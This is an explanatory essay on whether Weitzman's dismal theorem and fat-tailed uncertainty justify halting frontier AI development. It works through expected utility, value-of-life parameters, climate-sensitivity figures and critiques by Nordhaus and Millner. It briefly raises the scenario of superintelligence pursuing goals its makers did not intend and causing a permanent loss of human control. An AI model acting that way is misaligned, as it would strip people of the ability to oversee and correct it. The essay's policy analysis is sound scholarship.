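# Does fat-tailed uncertainty about AI catastrophe justify stopping AI development?

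## What is being claimed, and what would stopping AI development mean?

Economists most often judge a policy by cost-benefit analysis, in which they weight each possible gain and cost by its probability and subtract the costs from the gains. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this method has serious problems when the worst results have no clear limit and there is too little experience to show how likely they are. He named his result the "dismal theorem". Under those conditions, it implies that a small chance of catastrophe can dominate the calculation. His main case was climate change. He listed other dangers that might qualify, including asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems", but thought none of them nearly as critical.

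Economists have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Markus Brunnermeier, introducing a lecture on AI at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton series, classed AI with climate change as a "fat-tail" risk, a term explained below. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, drew on the dismal theorem in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture on AI and engineered pandemics. The main fear is that superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, would pursue goals its makers did not intend. Leigh cited a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

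If the theorem applies to AI, it seems to lead quickly to a drastic conclusion. The boldest form of the argument has five steps, and people can dispute each one separately.

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The dispute here is over how such a catastrophe would come about, and whether the danger has the same structure as climate change.
2. Nobody can put an upper limit on the size of that catastrophe or learn its probability from experience. This is the claim that AI risk is fat-tailed in the way climate risk is.
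3. The expected loss from going on (every possible loss multiplied by its probability, then summed) is therefore unlimited. To test this, one has to see how a small chance can outweigh everything else, and then whether the result survives once losses or utility have a limit. Extinction may be such a limit.
4. No finite benefit can outweigh an unlimited expected loss. Against this stand two questions: how much extinction risk the gains from AI would justify, and what to choose if stopping could end in disaster too.
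5. So AI development must stop. That follows only if a stop does better than the alternatives, which depends on whether the chance to learn favours waiting, on how long a delay is worth its cost, and on how the policies compare in practice.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström comes close to making this case. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He argues that releasing a powerful new AI model is worse, because the stakes are vastly larger and no one has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He concludes that the leading AI companies should stop.

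But Häggström bases that conclusion on his judgement that the present risk is in double-digit percentages, and on a burden of proof under which developers would have to show that the risk is small before they deploy. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, but he does not treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous consequences is notoriously treacherous. Someone could accept all of this and still reject the third step above.

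Other advocates of a stop need the theorem even less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that helped found the field of AI alignment, holds that human extinction is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods. Someone who believes that can argue for a stop using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The fat-tail argument matters for people who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely but cannot say how unlikely, or how bad it might be.

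### Utility, lives and hazards

An average in dollars or lives is a poor guide to how bad a gamble is. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the value each outcome has for the person facing it, which economists call its utility. Expected utility is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), a paper on automated planning, also describes Leonard Savage's later version of the theory, in which the probabilities are the decision-maker's own beliefs and can differ between people. Any probability of an AI catastrophe has to be of this kind, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate.

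Utility usually rises more slowly than wealth. An extra thousand dollars means more to a poor family than to a rich one, and economists call this diminishing marginal utility. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the standard formula, the utility of consumption C is

U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with the logarithm of C taking its place when γ is exactly 1. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−γ). Suppose a disaster leaves people with a tenth of what they have now. At γ = 1 an extra dollar becomes ten times as valuable to them, and at γ = 2, the value Weitzman thought plausible, a hundred times. Cut consumption to a hundredth and the multiple at γ = 2 is 10,000.

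A high γ counts against AI both by making collapse worse and by making abundance less valuable. At γ = 2 the formula reduces to −1/C, which stays below zero however rich people become. Doubling today's consumption closes half the distance to zero, and even infinite wealth would close only the other half.

The extinction risk that a planner would accept in economic models of AI can depend heavily on γ. The Stanford economist Charles Jones presented two such models at Markus' Academy. In the simpler one, a planner with γ = 1 would run AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept a risk of at most 0.0028 per cent, about one in 36,000, even if AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year. The two models differ in other respects too,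 but the results of both are highly sensitive to γ.

Economists weigh survival against consumption using the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. It does not put a price on any particular person. If someone would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied value is a thousand times that, or $10 million. At the same rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000. Jones points out in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* that this is more than a year's economic output per person, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

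Weitzman extended the concept from a person to a civilization. His value-of-life parameter, λ, is the rate, in multiples of consumption, at which a society would trade consumption against the probability of its own end. At λ = 100, roughly the figure for an individual life, people would want about 10 per cent more consumption to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of the end. Weitzman supposed that λ was much higher for civilization as a whole and used 1,000 as an example, but he admitted that nobody knows the actual value.

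When a danger recurs for as long as people are exposed to it, the useful quantity is a hazard rate, which is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up to about one chance in three over 40 years, which is the total in Jones's example. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a person who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, about 0.07 per cent a year, could expect to live some 1,400 years. Häggström applies the same reasoning to product launches. If a 2 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and by the 35th release humanity is more likely extinct than alive.

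### Risk, deep uncertainty and the shape of the tail

The arithmetic so far treats the probabilities as known. Some nearly are, such as the annual chance of a house fire, which Leigh puts at about 1 in 300 in the Australian Treasury lecture. Insurers can use that figure to set prices. Economists call this situation risk, meaning that the outcome is random but the odds are not in doubt. Under deep uncertainty, the odds themselves are unknown. Weitzman placed large asteroids nearer to risk, because astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions. He placed climate change nearer to deep uncertainty, because nobody has ever observed a planet respond to so much greenhouse gas so fast.

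Deep uncertainty changes the shape of a probability distribution, especially in its tails, the extreme outcomes at either end. A distribution is thin-tailed if the probability of outcomes falls at least exponentially as they become more extreme, and fat-tailed if it falls more slowly. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is thin-tailed. Statisticians get the Student-t distribution, which is also bell-shaped but fat-tailed, when they have to estimate the spread of a normal distribution from a limited number of observations. With fewer observations, the distribution has fewer "degrees of freedom" and fatter tails.

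Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result more than five scale units above the centre is about 3 in 10 million (for the normal distribution, a scale unit is one standard deviation). Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance is nearly 8 in 1,000, some 27,000 times as high. A result more than ten units above the centre is all but impossible under the normal distribution, but still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance under the Student-t.

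Weitzman explained that an analyst can cut off a thin-tailed distribution at some distant point and still have a good approximation of everything that matters. If the tails are fat and losses have no limit, the approximation is not guaranteed to be good in general, and the answer may depend on where the analyst made the cut.

A fat tail is also different from a high probability of disaster. Someone can think an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent likely and still believe that its size is limited and its odds are fairly well understood. Someone else can put the chance at one in a thousand but have no idea how bad the catastrophe could be. So the survey medians of 5 and 10 per cent are alarming, but they do not support the second step of the argument.

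### Four policies

"Stopping AI" can mean several things. The question here concerns frontier development, which means building general-purpose systems more capable than any that now exist. We need to distinguish four policies towards it.

A stop is an end to frontier development with no planned restart. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a stop through a global ban and a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom observes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. This definition of a stop does not specify what happens to AI systems already in use, or whether narrower AI research may continue.

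A pause is a halt with a time limit or with stated conditions for restarting. The physicist Max Tegmark advocates a pause. According to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, his conditions for restarting are a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be kept under control and strong public support for creating it. Someone has to decide how much agreement and support is enough, and if the conditions are never met, the pause becomes a stop.

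Under pacing, AI development continues, but rules on risk, computing power or dates hold it below full speed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The aim is to give safety work time to keep up, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Because his company sells frontier AI, he has an interest in development continuing, but also in its not being slowed down.

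Managed deployment means continued development and release under testing, monitoring, liability or licensing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience, with the alignment of AI systems as only one part. Managed deployment does not directly limit the speed of development, and it leaves open what a government should do if a model fails its tests and a competitor's model is a month behind.

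The five-step argument is against full speed, meaning development as fast as money and computer chips allow. Even if it succeeds, it does not show that stopping is the right choice, because pacing, a pause and managed deployment are also alternatives to full speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full speed carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, pacing 4 per cent and a stop 2 per cent, since other dangers would remain. Full speed is then the most dangerous of the three, but the choice between pacing and a stop depends on what would be given up to remove the last two percentage points of risk. Amodei (2026) rejects full speed without supporting a stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asks for legal speed limits.

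An advocate of a stop can reply that the invented numbers don't matter if the expected loss is unlimited, because 4 per cent of it is as unlimited as 10 per cent, and pacing fails along with full speed. But the same argument counts against a stop unless a stop removes every chance of an unbounded catastrophe, from AI built in secret or from anything else. Otherwise the expected loss under a stop is unlimited too, and the calculation cannot rank the policies. Weitzman saw a version of this difficulty in his own theorem and asked whether, taken too literally, it would "freeze all progress". For climate change, he took the theorem to favour a more cautious approach to emissions, but wrote that he did not know how much more cautious.

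## How can a small chance of catastrophe outweigh everything else?

Suppose people today could give up some consumption to guarantee one extra unit of consumption to people living about two centuries from now. They should give up very little if their descendants will be far richer than they are, because the extra unit will hardly matter. But if a catastrophe leaves those descendants destitute, the extra unit could be worth giving up a great deal. Weitzman averaged over all such futures, weighting each by its probability, and used the resulting amount to measure how much people today lose from uncertainty about the future. According to the dismal theorem, this amount has no upper limit under fairly ordinary assumptions.

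### An unknown multiplier

The model has two periods, now and the future. Consumption today is 1, and C is future consumption after subtracting all the damage from climate change. It is easier to work with the logarithm of C, which Weitzman wrote as

ln C = μ + sZ.

Here μ is expected growth, Z is a random shock with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and s is the scale that multiplies the shock. In a very rough analogy with the climate, Z is the greenhouse gases people emit, and s is how strongly the planet responds to them. We assume that people know μ, so the problem comes from their uncertainty about s.

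With the utility function introduced earlier, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), which is the same as e^(−γ ln C). The value of an extra unit therefore rises exponentially as log consumption falls. At γ = 2, it goes up 7.4-fold each time ln C drops by 1. The price that people today should pay for one sure unit in the future is

price = β E[C^(−γ)] = β E[e^(−γ(μ + sZ))],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for people caring less about the distant future.

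If Z follows a normal distribution and people know s, this works out as

price = β e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2).

Economists use this formula constantly, and it always gives a finite answer, but that answer rises very quickly with s because s is squared inside an exponent. If γ = 2, β = 1 and there is no expected growth (μ = 0), the price is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 66 million when s is 3. Someone who is almost certain that s is 1, but allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is 3, should pay more than 65,000, nearly all of it because of the unlikely value.

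So the result depends on how much probability people should give to large values of s. They can base this on n past observations, which Weitzman interpreted loosely as the findings of n scientific studies, and on what they believed beforehand. He assumed that their initial probability for each value of s was proportional to s^(−k), so a higher k means more initial confidence that s is small. He chose this form because it does not depend on the units in which people express s.

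Observations of modest shocks are evidence against a large s, because a run of modest shocks would be unlikely if s were large. Once s is very large, doubling it halves the likelihood of each observation, so ten observations make the doubled value about a thousand times less credible, but still possible. In general, n observations contribute a factor of s^(−n). Combined with the initial beliefs, they leave a probability for very large s that falls in proportion to s^(−(n+k)).

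To find the price when s is unknown, we multiply the price at each s by the probability of that s and add up the results. As s grows, the probability falls as a power of s, while the price rises exponentially in s². For every finite n and k, the price eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the total is infinite.

Weitzman's proof does not need the normal distribution. For any bad shock z that has some chance of happening, the value of an extra unit of consumption after that shock grows in proportion to e^(γ|z|s), which is exponential in s and so again grows faster than any power of s. The result holds even if the shocks themselves have a maximum size, because the unknown s multiplies them. It also does not depend on γ being 2. It is enough that people's aversion to risk does not shrink to zero as their consumption approaches zero.

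### The race in the tail

Uncertainty about s also changes the probability distribution of future consumption. If the shocks are normal, having to estimate s from data turns the distribution of log consumption into the Student-t described earlier. Its far tail falls off only as a power of the distance from the centre, and that power is n + k. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, an earlier version of the article, worked through the case of k = 1, which gives a Student-t with n degrees of freedom. (In general the usual count is n + k − 1. The 2009 article has n + k, a slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

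Both halves of the theorem had precedents. Michael Schwarz showed in 1999 that uncertainty about scale produces power-law tails, and John Geweke pointed out in 2001 that some fat-tailed distributions make the price infinite (Millner 2013, *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*). Weitzman combined the two results and asked what they meant for climate policy.

A made-up case shows where the infinity comes from. It keeps γ = 2, β = 1 and μ = 0, and assumes that k = 1 and that people have nine observations with an average squared shock of 1. For each level of future consumption, the table shows the value of an extra unit multiplied by the probability density at that level, first for a normal distribution with s = 1 and then for the Student-t that people would have to use.

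| Future consumption, relative to today | Value of an extra unit | Contribution to the price, normal | Contribution to the price, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 55 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 1/150 | 22,000 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 1/22,000 | 490 million | 4 × 10^(−14) | 720 |
| 1/490 million | 2 × 10^17 | 10^(−70) | 470 million |

The two distributions nearly agree about a future in which people have a seventh of today's consumption. They disagree completely about the bottom row, and under the Student-t the contributions go on growing for ever below it. But nobody could survive on a 490-millionth of today's consumption. The theorem gets its infinity from futures in which consumption is positive but absurdly small, and this is one of the places where critics have attacked it. (According to Millner, the others are the fat tails themselves and the relevance of this price to cost-benefit analysis.)

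### Why more data does not cure it

Learning from more observations thins the tail, but the price stays infinite for any finite number of them. With 999 observations instead of nine, the contributions shrink after the first row, as they do under the normal distribution, and start to grow again only when consumption has dropped to about 10^(−216) of today's level. From there they grow without limit, so the price is still infinite. With infinitely many observations, people would know that s is 1 and the price would be 7.4.

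If consumption cannot fall below some minimum, the price is finite, but it can depend heavily on that minimum. With nine observations, the price is about 25 if the minimum is a hundredth of today's consumption, 98 if it is a thousandth, and 170,000 if it is a millionth. With 99 observations, the price is about 8 in all three cases, close to the true value of 7.4. But if the minimum is 10^(−60) of today's consumption, the price is in the hundreds of thousands even with 99 observations.

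Mathematicians call this pointwise but not uniform convergence. For any given minimum level of consumption, enough data will bring the price close to its true value, but no single amount of data is enough for every minimum. An economist who cannot say how low consumption could go therefore cannot say how much data would be enough.

The same figures show that the theorem can be true and make no practical difference. With 99 observations, it matters only to someone who takes seriously a minimum of something like 10^(−60). Weitzman accepted this, writing that conventional analysis corresponds to situations where people's knowledge, n + k, is reasonably large compared with what they could lose. He claimed that climate change is a case where they know little and could lose almost everything. Whether the theorem matters for some other danger depends on how much people know about that danger, which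 can't be worked out from the algebra.

### What people would pay to survive

To get finite numbers, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, D, at or below which a society dies. He admitted this was ad hoc and argued only that it was better than the alternatives. Its advantage is that D is linked to the value-of-life parameter λ, for which economists have at least rough figures.

The link is easiest to see at γ = 2. Give death a utility of zero. The utility of any consumption above D is then

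U(C) = 1/D − 1/C.

At today's consumption of 1, utility is 1/D − 1 and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1. A small probability q of death therefore costs as much as losing q(1/D − 1) units of consumption. The rate of exchange between the two is λ, so

λ = 1/D − 1, or D = 1/(1 + λ).

At λ = 100, the figure for an individual life, D is about 1 per cent of today's consumption, and at λ = 1,000 it is about 0.1 per cent. A society that places a higher value on its own survival therefore has to consider more extreme losses. According to the dismal theorem, the amount of present consumption that society would give up for one sure extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

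We can now work out what share of its consumption a society would pay to remove a catastrophe of probability q altogether. Call the share w. If the society pays nothing, it survives with probability 1 − q and has a utility of λ if it does, so its expected utility is (1 − q)λ. If it pays, it survives for certain with consumption 1 − w, and its utility is 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w). The most it would pay is the w that makes the two equal:

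1/(1 − w) = 1 + qλ, so w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and q is 0.005, a 1-in-200 chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Then qλ is 5 and w is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Ignoring any discount for the catastrophe being far off, people would give up five-sixths of their consumption to eliminate a danger that will probably never happen.

The result depends on q and λ only through their product.

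| Probability of catastrophe (q) | Share worth paying at λ = 100 | Share worth paying at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 98% |

A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh almost everything else, but a tiny chance doesn't necessarily do so. At λ = 1,000, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is worth 0.1 per cent of consumption, an ordinary amount to spend on safety. λ would have to be a million for avoiding that chance to be worth half of consumption.

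The share a society would pay never reaches 100 per cent, because each further unit becomes more painful to give up as the society gets poorer. Even if catastrophe were certain, it would pay a share of λ/(1 + λ), which would leave it with exactly D. For any finite λ, however large, the expected loss from going on with AI is also finite. The third step of the five-step argument requires that loss to be unlimited, so anyone defending it has to claim that λ is infinite or has no meaningful upper limit.

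The 83 per cent also does not depend on fat tails. The formula has one catastrophe with one known probability, and the answer follows from the two inputs and the utility function by ordinary expected utility. At λ = 100, a 5 per cent chance of extinction gives the same 83 per cent. Fat tails matter earlier, when estimating q, because we cannot safely round the probability of the very worst outcomes down to zero.

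Few policies remove a danger completely, but the formula can be extended to a policy that lowers the probability of catastrophe from q to r. The same steps give w = x/(1 + x), where x = λ(q − r)/(1 − r). In Weitzman's example, halving the risk from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent is worth about 71 per cent of consumption, against 83 per cent for removing it. People would pay most of that 83 per cent just to halve the risk, because a sacrifice that large leaves them little to spend on removing the rest. A very high willingness to pay for safety therefore does not by itself show that they should choose the policy that removes the most risk.

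### The climate numbers

Weitzman thought extreme warming was likely enough for this to matter in practice. He started from climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He gave equal weight to the 22 studies of it that the UN's climate panel had cited in 2007. Their average probability of a sensitivity above 7°C was 5 per cent. He judged from their upper tails that the probability of more than 10°C was about 1 per cent.

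He then included a feedback that the studies left out. Warming can release carbon now held in permafrost and other soils, which causes further warming. In a standard formula, sensitivity in degrees is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures the strength of the feedbacks, so when g is close to 1, a small increase in it raises sensitivity enormously. Using an estimate by Margaret Torn and John Harte that carbon releases add 0.067 to g, he found that the value with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded rose from 7°C to 11.5°C, and the value with a 1 per cent chance rose from 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded these down to a 5 per cent chance of warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C, over roughly two centuries.

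These startling figures come from averaging studies of uneven quality, estimating the tail by eye, and applying a correction where it most affects the result. He himself called them "wildly uncertain", but he thought this supported his point that nobody can estimate such probabilities well.

Much depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a normal curve and a curve with a fat, power-law tail exactly to the same two estimates, a 50 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15 per cent chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The curves give fairly similar probabilities of exceeding 6°C, 2 per cent for the normal curve and 6 per cent for the fat-tailed one. For exceeding 10°C, the normal curve gives a probability of 7 in 10 million and the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4 per cent, about 20,000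 times as much.

In its 2021 assessment, the UN climate panel, the IPCC, put climate sensitivity very likely between 2°C and 5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Weitzman's 22 studies implied a 5 per cent probability of a sensitivity above 7°C, which is now well outside the IPCC's range. Scientists have learned more since then, so n in the model has gone up, and his figures look too high given current knowledge. But "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, so the range does not show how quickly the remaining probability falls above 5°C.

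The theorem also depends on how much high temperatures would reduce consumption. Weitzman calculated that, under the damage formula then standard in climate economics, 10°C of warming would reduce output by 19 per cent. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damages that small, even a fat tail of temperatures would not produce a catastrophe. In his 2009 model, Weitzman had instead assumed that log consumption falls in a straight line with temperature, so that each further degree destroys the same proportion of whatever is left. If temperature has no upper limit, consumption can then fall arbitrarily close to zero. He believed that losses do compound in some such way at high temperatures, but conceded that he could not prove it and added that nobody could prove the opposite.

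### A precautionary principle, case by case

Weitzman described the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where possible losses have no clear limit. He wrote that a "rule of reason" should decide case by case whether the principle applies, and he did not mean that every imaginable disaster should stop people from acting. The decision depends on how much people have learned from experience, how much they could rule out beforehand, and how much they stand to lose. The principle does not apply to a danger that can harm only one part of an economy, because the damage it can do is limited.

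Where the principle does apply, it first shifts the burden of proof. Weitzman thought that economists who leave the extreme tail out of a cost-benefit analysis should have to explain why it does not matter. Many left it out without saying so. They ran a computer model of the climate and the economy many times with randomly chosen inputs and averaged the results. But if a catastrophe has a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in each run, a thousand runs will usually contain none, and the average will look reassuring. He wanted modellers to sample the worst cases far more often than chance would, and to include outcomes in which people lose 99 per cent of their consumption or more.

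Weitzman did not think the theorem determined how much governments should spend. In one form of the model, the amount worth paying to avoid fat-tailed uncertainty approaches 100 per cent of consumption as λ grows, but he immediately added that nobody should conclude from this that we ought to spend everything on climate change. In the 2007 version, he expressed his worry about freezing all progress more concretely by asking whether people should have forgone the industrial revolution because of the greenhouse gases it produced.

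An observer in 1800 with little relevant experience and a high λ could have used Weitzman's theorem to argue against coal, and would have been right that the long-run consequences were open-ended. But forgoing coal would have meant forgoing most of the wealth and medicine of the next two centuries, and the theorem has no term for those benefits. It values a sure unit of future consumption, but does not compare two courses of action that each have their own benefits and risks. Weitzman raised a version of this problem when he asked how to weigh the fat tail of climate change against the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and said he did not have the answer.

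Weitzman recommended a balance between giving up cost-benefit analysis because of the theorem and treating λ as just another number to plug in. He thought economists should present their estimates as much less certain than they usually do, and put more research into the worst outcomes and less into refining the most likely ones. For any policy meant to make a fat tail thinner, he thought they should ask what it would cost overall and how much of the tail it would remove.

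## Does the result survive limits on utility and on losses?

Few economists have disputed the algebra of the dismal theorem, but some have questioned whether an infinite price matters, whether the tail is so fat, and whether near-zero consumption can be infinitely bad. Millner reviewed these objections in 2013 and concluded that changes to Weitzman's model can answer the first two, but that the third stands.

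### An infinite price and a finite payment

In the theorem, the price of the first guaranteed unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that the best total payment is still finite wherever this price is the right measure to use.

An invented example shows why. Suppose γ is 2 and people in the future will have what people have today, except for a 1-in-1,000 chance that they will have nothing. The first amount saved for them, however small, is infinitely valuable because it might go to someone with nothing. But once people have saved 1 per cent of today's consumption, nobody in the future can have less than that, and one more unit is worth at most 10,000 times as much as a unit today. Multiplied by the 1-in-1,000 chance, that comes to 10. The value keeps falling as savings grow, and people should stop saving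 at about 6 per cent, ignoring any discount for time. If the chance of ruin were one in a million, they should stop at about 0.6 per cent.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010) made the related complaint in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem contains no policies. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, their fat tail would not affect what we should do.

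Millner had an answer to both complaints. The invented case needs a store that is certain to survive the catastrophe, and he thought this unrealistic for the climate, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a catastrophe is conceivable under a wide range of policies. He therefore changed the model so that spending only makes the tail thinner. Suppose that at high temperatures T, the probability density falls in proportion to T^(−g) and consumption falls in proportion to T^(−d). For γ above 1, expected utility is then finite only if

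g > 1 + d(γ − 1).

A stricter policy raises g, but if no policy raises it far enough, expected utility is minus infinity whatever people do. Millner took d = 2 from Nordhaus's climate model and g = 2 from a study of climate feedbacks. With those values, the condition fails for any γ of 1.5 or more, including Weitzman's value of 2. Weitzman later estimated steeper damages, which make d about 6.7, and the condition then fails for any γ of about 1.15 or more.

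So the infinity can affect the choice of policy as well as the price of one unit. Ordinary expected utility cannot rank policies that all have an expected utility of minus infinity, so Millner also considered a rule that compares policies up to some maximum temperature and then raises that maximum without limit. If any policy is best under this rule, it is to give up all present consumption. That recommendation is absurd, which is a reason to doubt how the model values extreme poverty.

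### A limit on warming does not limit the loss

Christopher Costello and colleagues showed in 2010 that the infinity disappears if climate sensitivity has a finite maximum. Nordhaus proposed a maximum based on an Antarctic ice core that records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. A simple statistical fit to this record overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the estimate can serve as an upper limit. After allowing for the extra warming near the poles, Nordhaus got about 11°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

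He also rejected Weitzman's method of estimating the tail, which was to average the upper limits of 22 studies. Averaging is correct only if all the studies use the same data. Suppose one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. The average of their upper limits is more than 15 times as high as the limit from pooling the observations, because the small study counts as much as the large one.

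The time the planet takes to finish warming rises roughly with the square of climate sensitivity. In a simple model that Millner worked through, warming by any given date therefore also has a maximum, even if sensitivity has no upper limit.

These limits all apply to temperature, but welfare depends on how temperature affects people. Millner pointed out that the studies that avoided the infinity also assumed that consumption stays above zero at every temperature, even those that would boil human blood. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, and there is any chance of reaching that temperature, expected utility is again minus infinity for any γ of 1 or more. He cited work by the economist Simon Dietz in which a standard climate model could produce complete collapse with a climate sensitivity as low as 3°C, which is now the IPCC's best estimate.

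Weitzman derives the fat tail by assuming that the unknown s multiplies shocks to the logarithm of consumption. Millner conceded that he could find no good argument for this assumption beyond simplicity and familiarity. Anyone who applies the theorem to another danger therefore has to give a separate reason to think its tail is fat.

### How thin the tail has to be

Nordhaus showed that whether a fat tail produces an infinity depends on both the tail's thickness and people's aversion to risk, γ. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^a, so that a higher a means a thinner tail. At γ = 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit a hundred times as valuable. For the price to be finite, each tenfold deeper fall must be more than a hundred times less likely, so a must be greater than 2. In general, the price is finite if a is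 greater than γ, and expected utility is finite if a is greater than γ − 1.

Weitzman needed no such condition because he put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, c. A fall to 10^(−101) of today's level is then only slightly less likely than a fall to 10^(−100), so the probability shrinks more slowly than any positive power of c as c approaches zero. Nordhaus objected that this choice of variable is an additional assumption.

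He examined how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Disasters were common. About 11 per cent of the periods included a fall of at least 15 per cent, and about 1 per cent included a fall of more than half. He estimated a at 4.2 across all the disasters. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem, because with an a of 3, the theorem would require γ to be at least 4.

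That threshold is one too high, because Nordhaus's estimates describe the cumulative distribution, for which the threshold for γ is a. If γ is 2, his conclusion still holds for the full set of disasters, but it is less certain for the worst ones. For falls of more than 70 per cent, he estimated a at 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, so a value of 2 or less is quite possible. He noted that the standard error was probably too small, and that the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Such data are also a limited guide to a global catastrophe, because each of these countries collapsed while others could still trade with it, send aid or take in refugees.

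### A floor under utility

At γ = 2, the standard formula puts the utility of zero consumption at minus infinity. Nordhaus illustrated the implication with a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to see why one should.

This problem was known before the dismal theorem. In 1934, the mathematician Karl Menger showed that any utility function without limits allows some gamble that expected utility cannot sensibly value. John Geweke gave a similar warning about the standard utility formula in a 2001 article, one of the forerunners of the dismal theorem.

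Kenneth Arrow proved in 1974 that if utility has a floor, and rises with consumption but more and more slowly, then expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite average payoff. He later returned to the case for limits on utility with Marcel Priebsch. Robert Pindyck (2011) instead capped the value of an extra unit of consumption, and found that people might then prefer a fat-tailed distribution to a thin-tailed one. This can happen because a thin-tailed distribution may give more probability to moderately bad outcomes, and with a low enough cap the very worst outcomes are not much worse than those. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, rebuilt Nordhaus's climate model with utility functions that keep expected utility finite under heavy tails.

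A floor under utility limits the total loss. Weitzman's price is finite only if the value of an extra unit of consumption is also limited when people have nothing. A simple way to meet both conditions is to add a small constant, v, to consumption before applying the utility formula. At γ = 2, an extra unit is then worth ((1 + v)/(C + v))² times as much at consumption C as it is today. The choice of v also fixes how much people value avoiding ruin, because λ = 1 + 1/v if having nothing counts as death. An extra unit is therefore worth λ² times as much to people with nothing as to people today.

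Now suppose again that the future will be like the present, except for a probability p that people will have nothing. With no discount for time,

price = (1 − p) + pλ².

In the table, p is 1 in 1,000. The last column gives the share of consumption that people would pay to remove the danger completely.

| Value of survival (λ) | Price of the first sure unit | Share worth paying to remove the danger |
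|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.003 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 11 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100,001 | 91% |

Every figure is finite, but its size depends largely on the choice of floor. Increasing λ from 100 to 1,000 raises the price about ninetyfold, even though the danger is the same.

Millner did a similar calculation with γ = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution. When he lowered his version of the constant from 1 to 0.001, the price rose by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it above 1 hardly changed the price, and he suggested that constants in this range might be a good choice for fat-tailed risks. But they imply a λ of only 1.6 or less. People with such a low λ would accept a 1-in-100 chance of losing everything in return for less than 2 per cent more consumption. Estimates for individual lives put λ near 100, where the price is still very sensitive to the constant.

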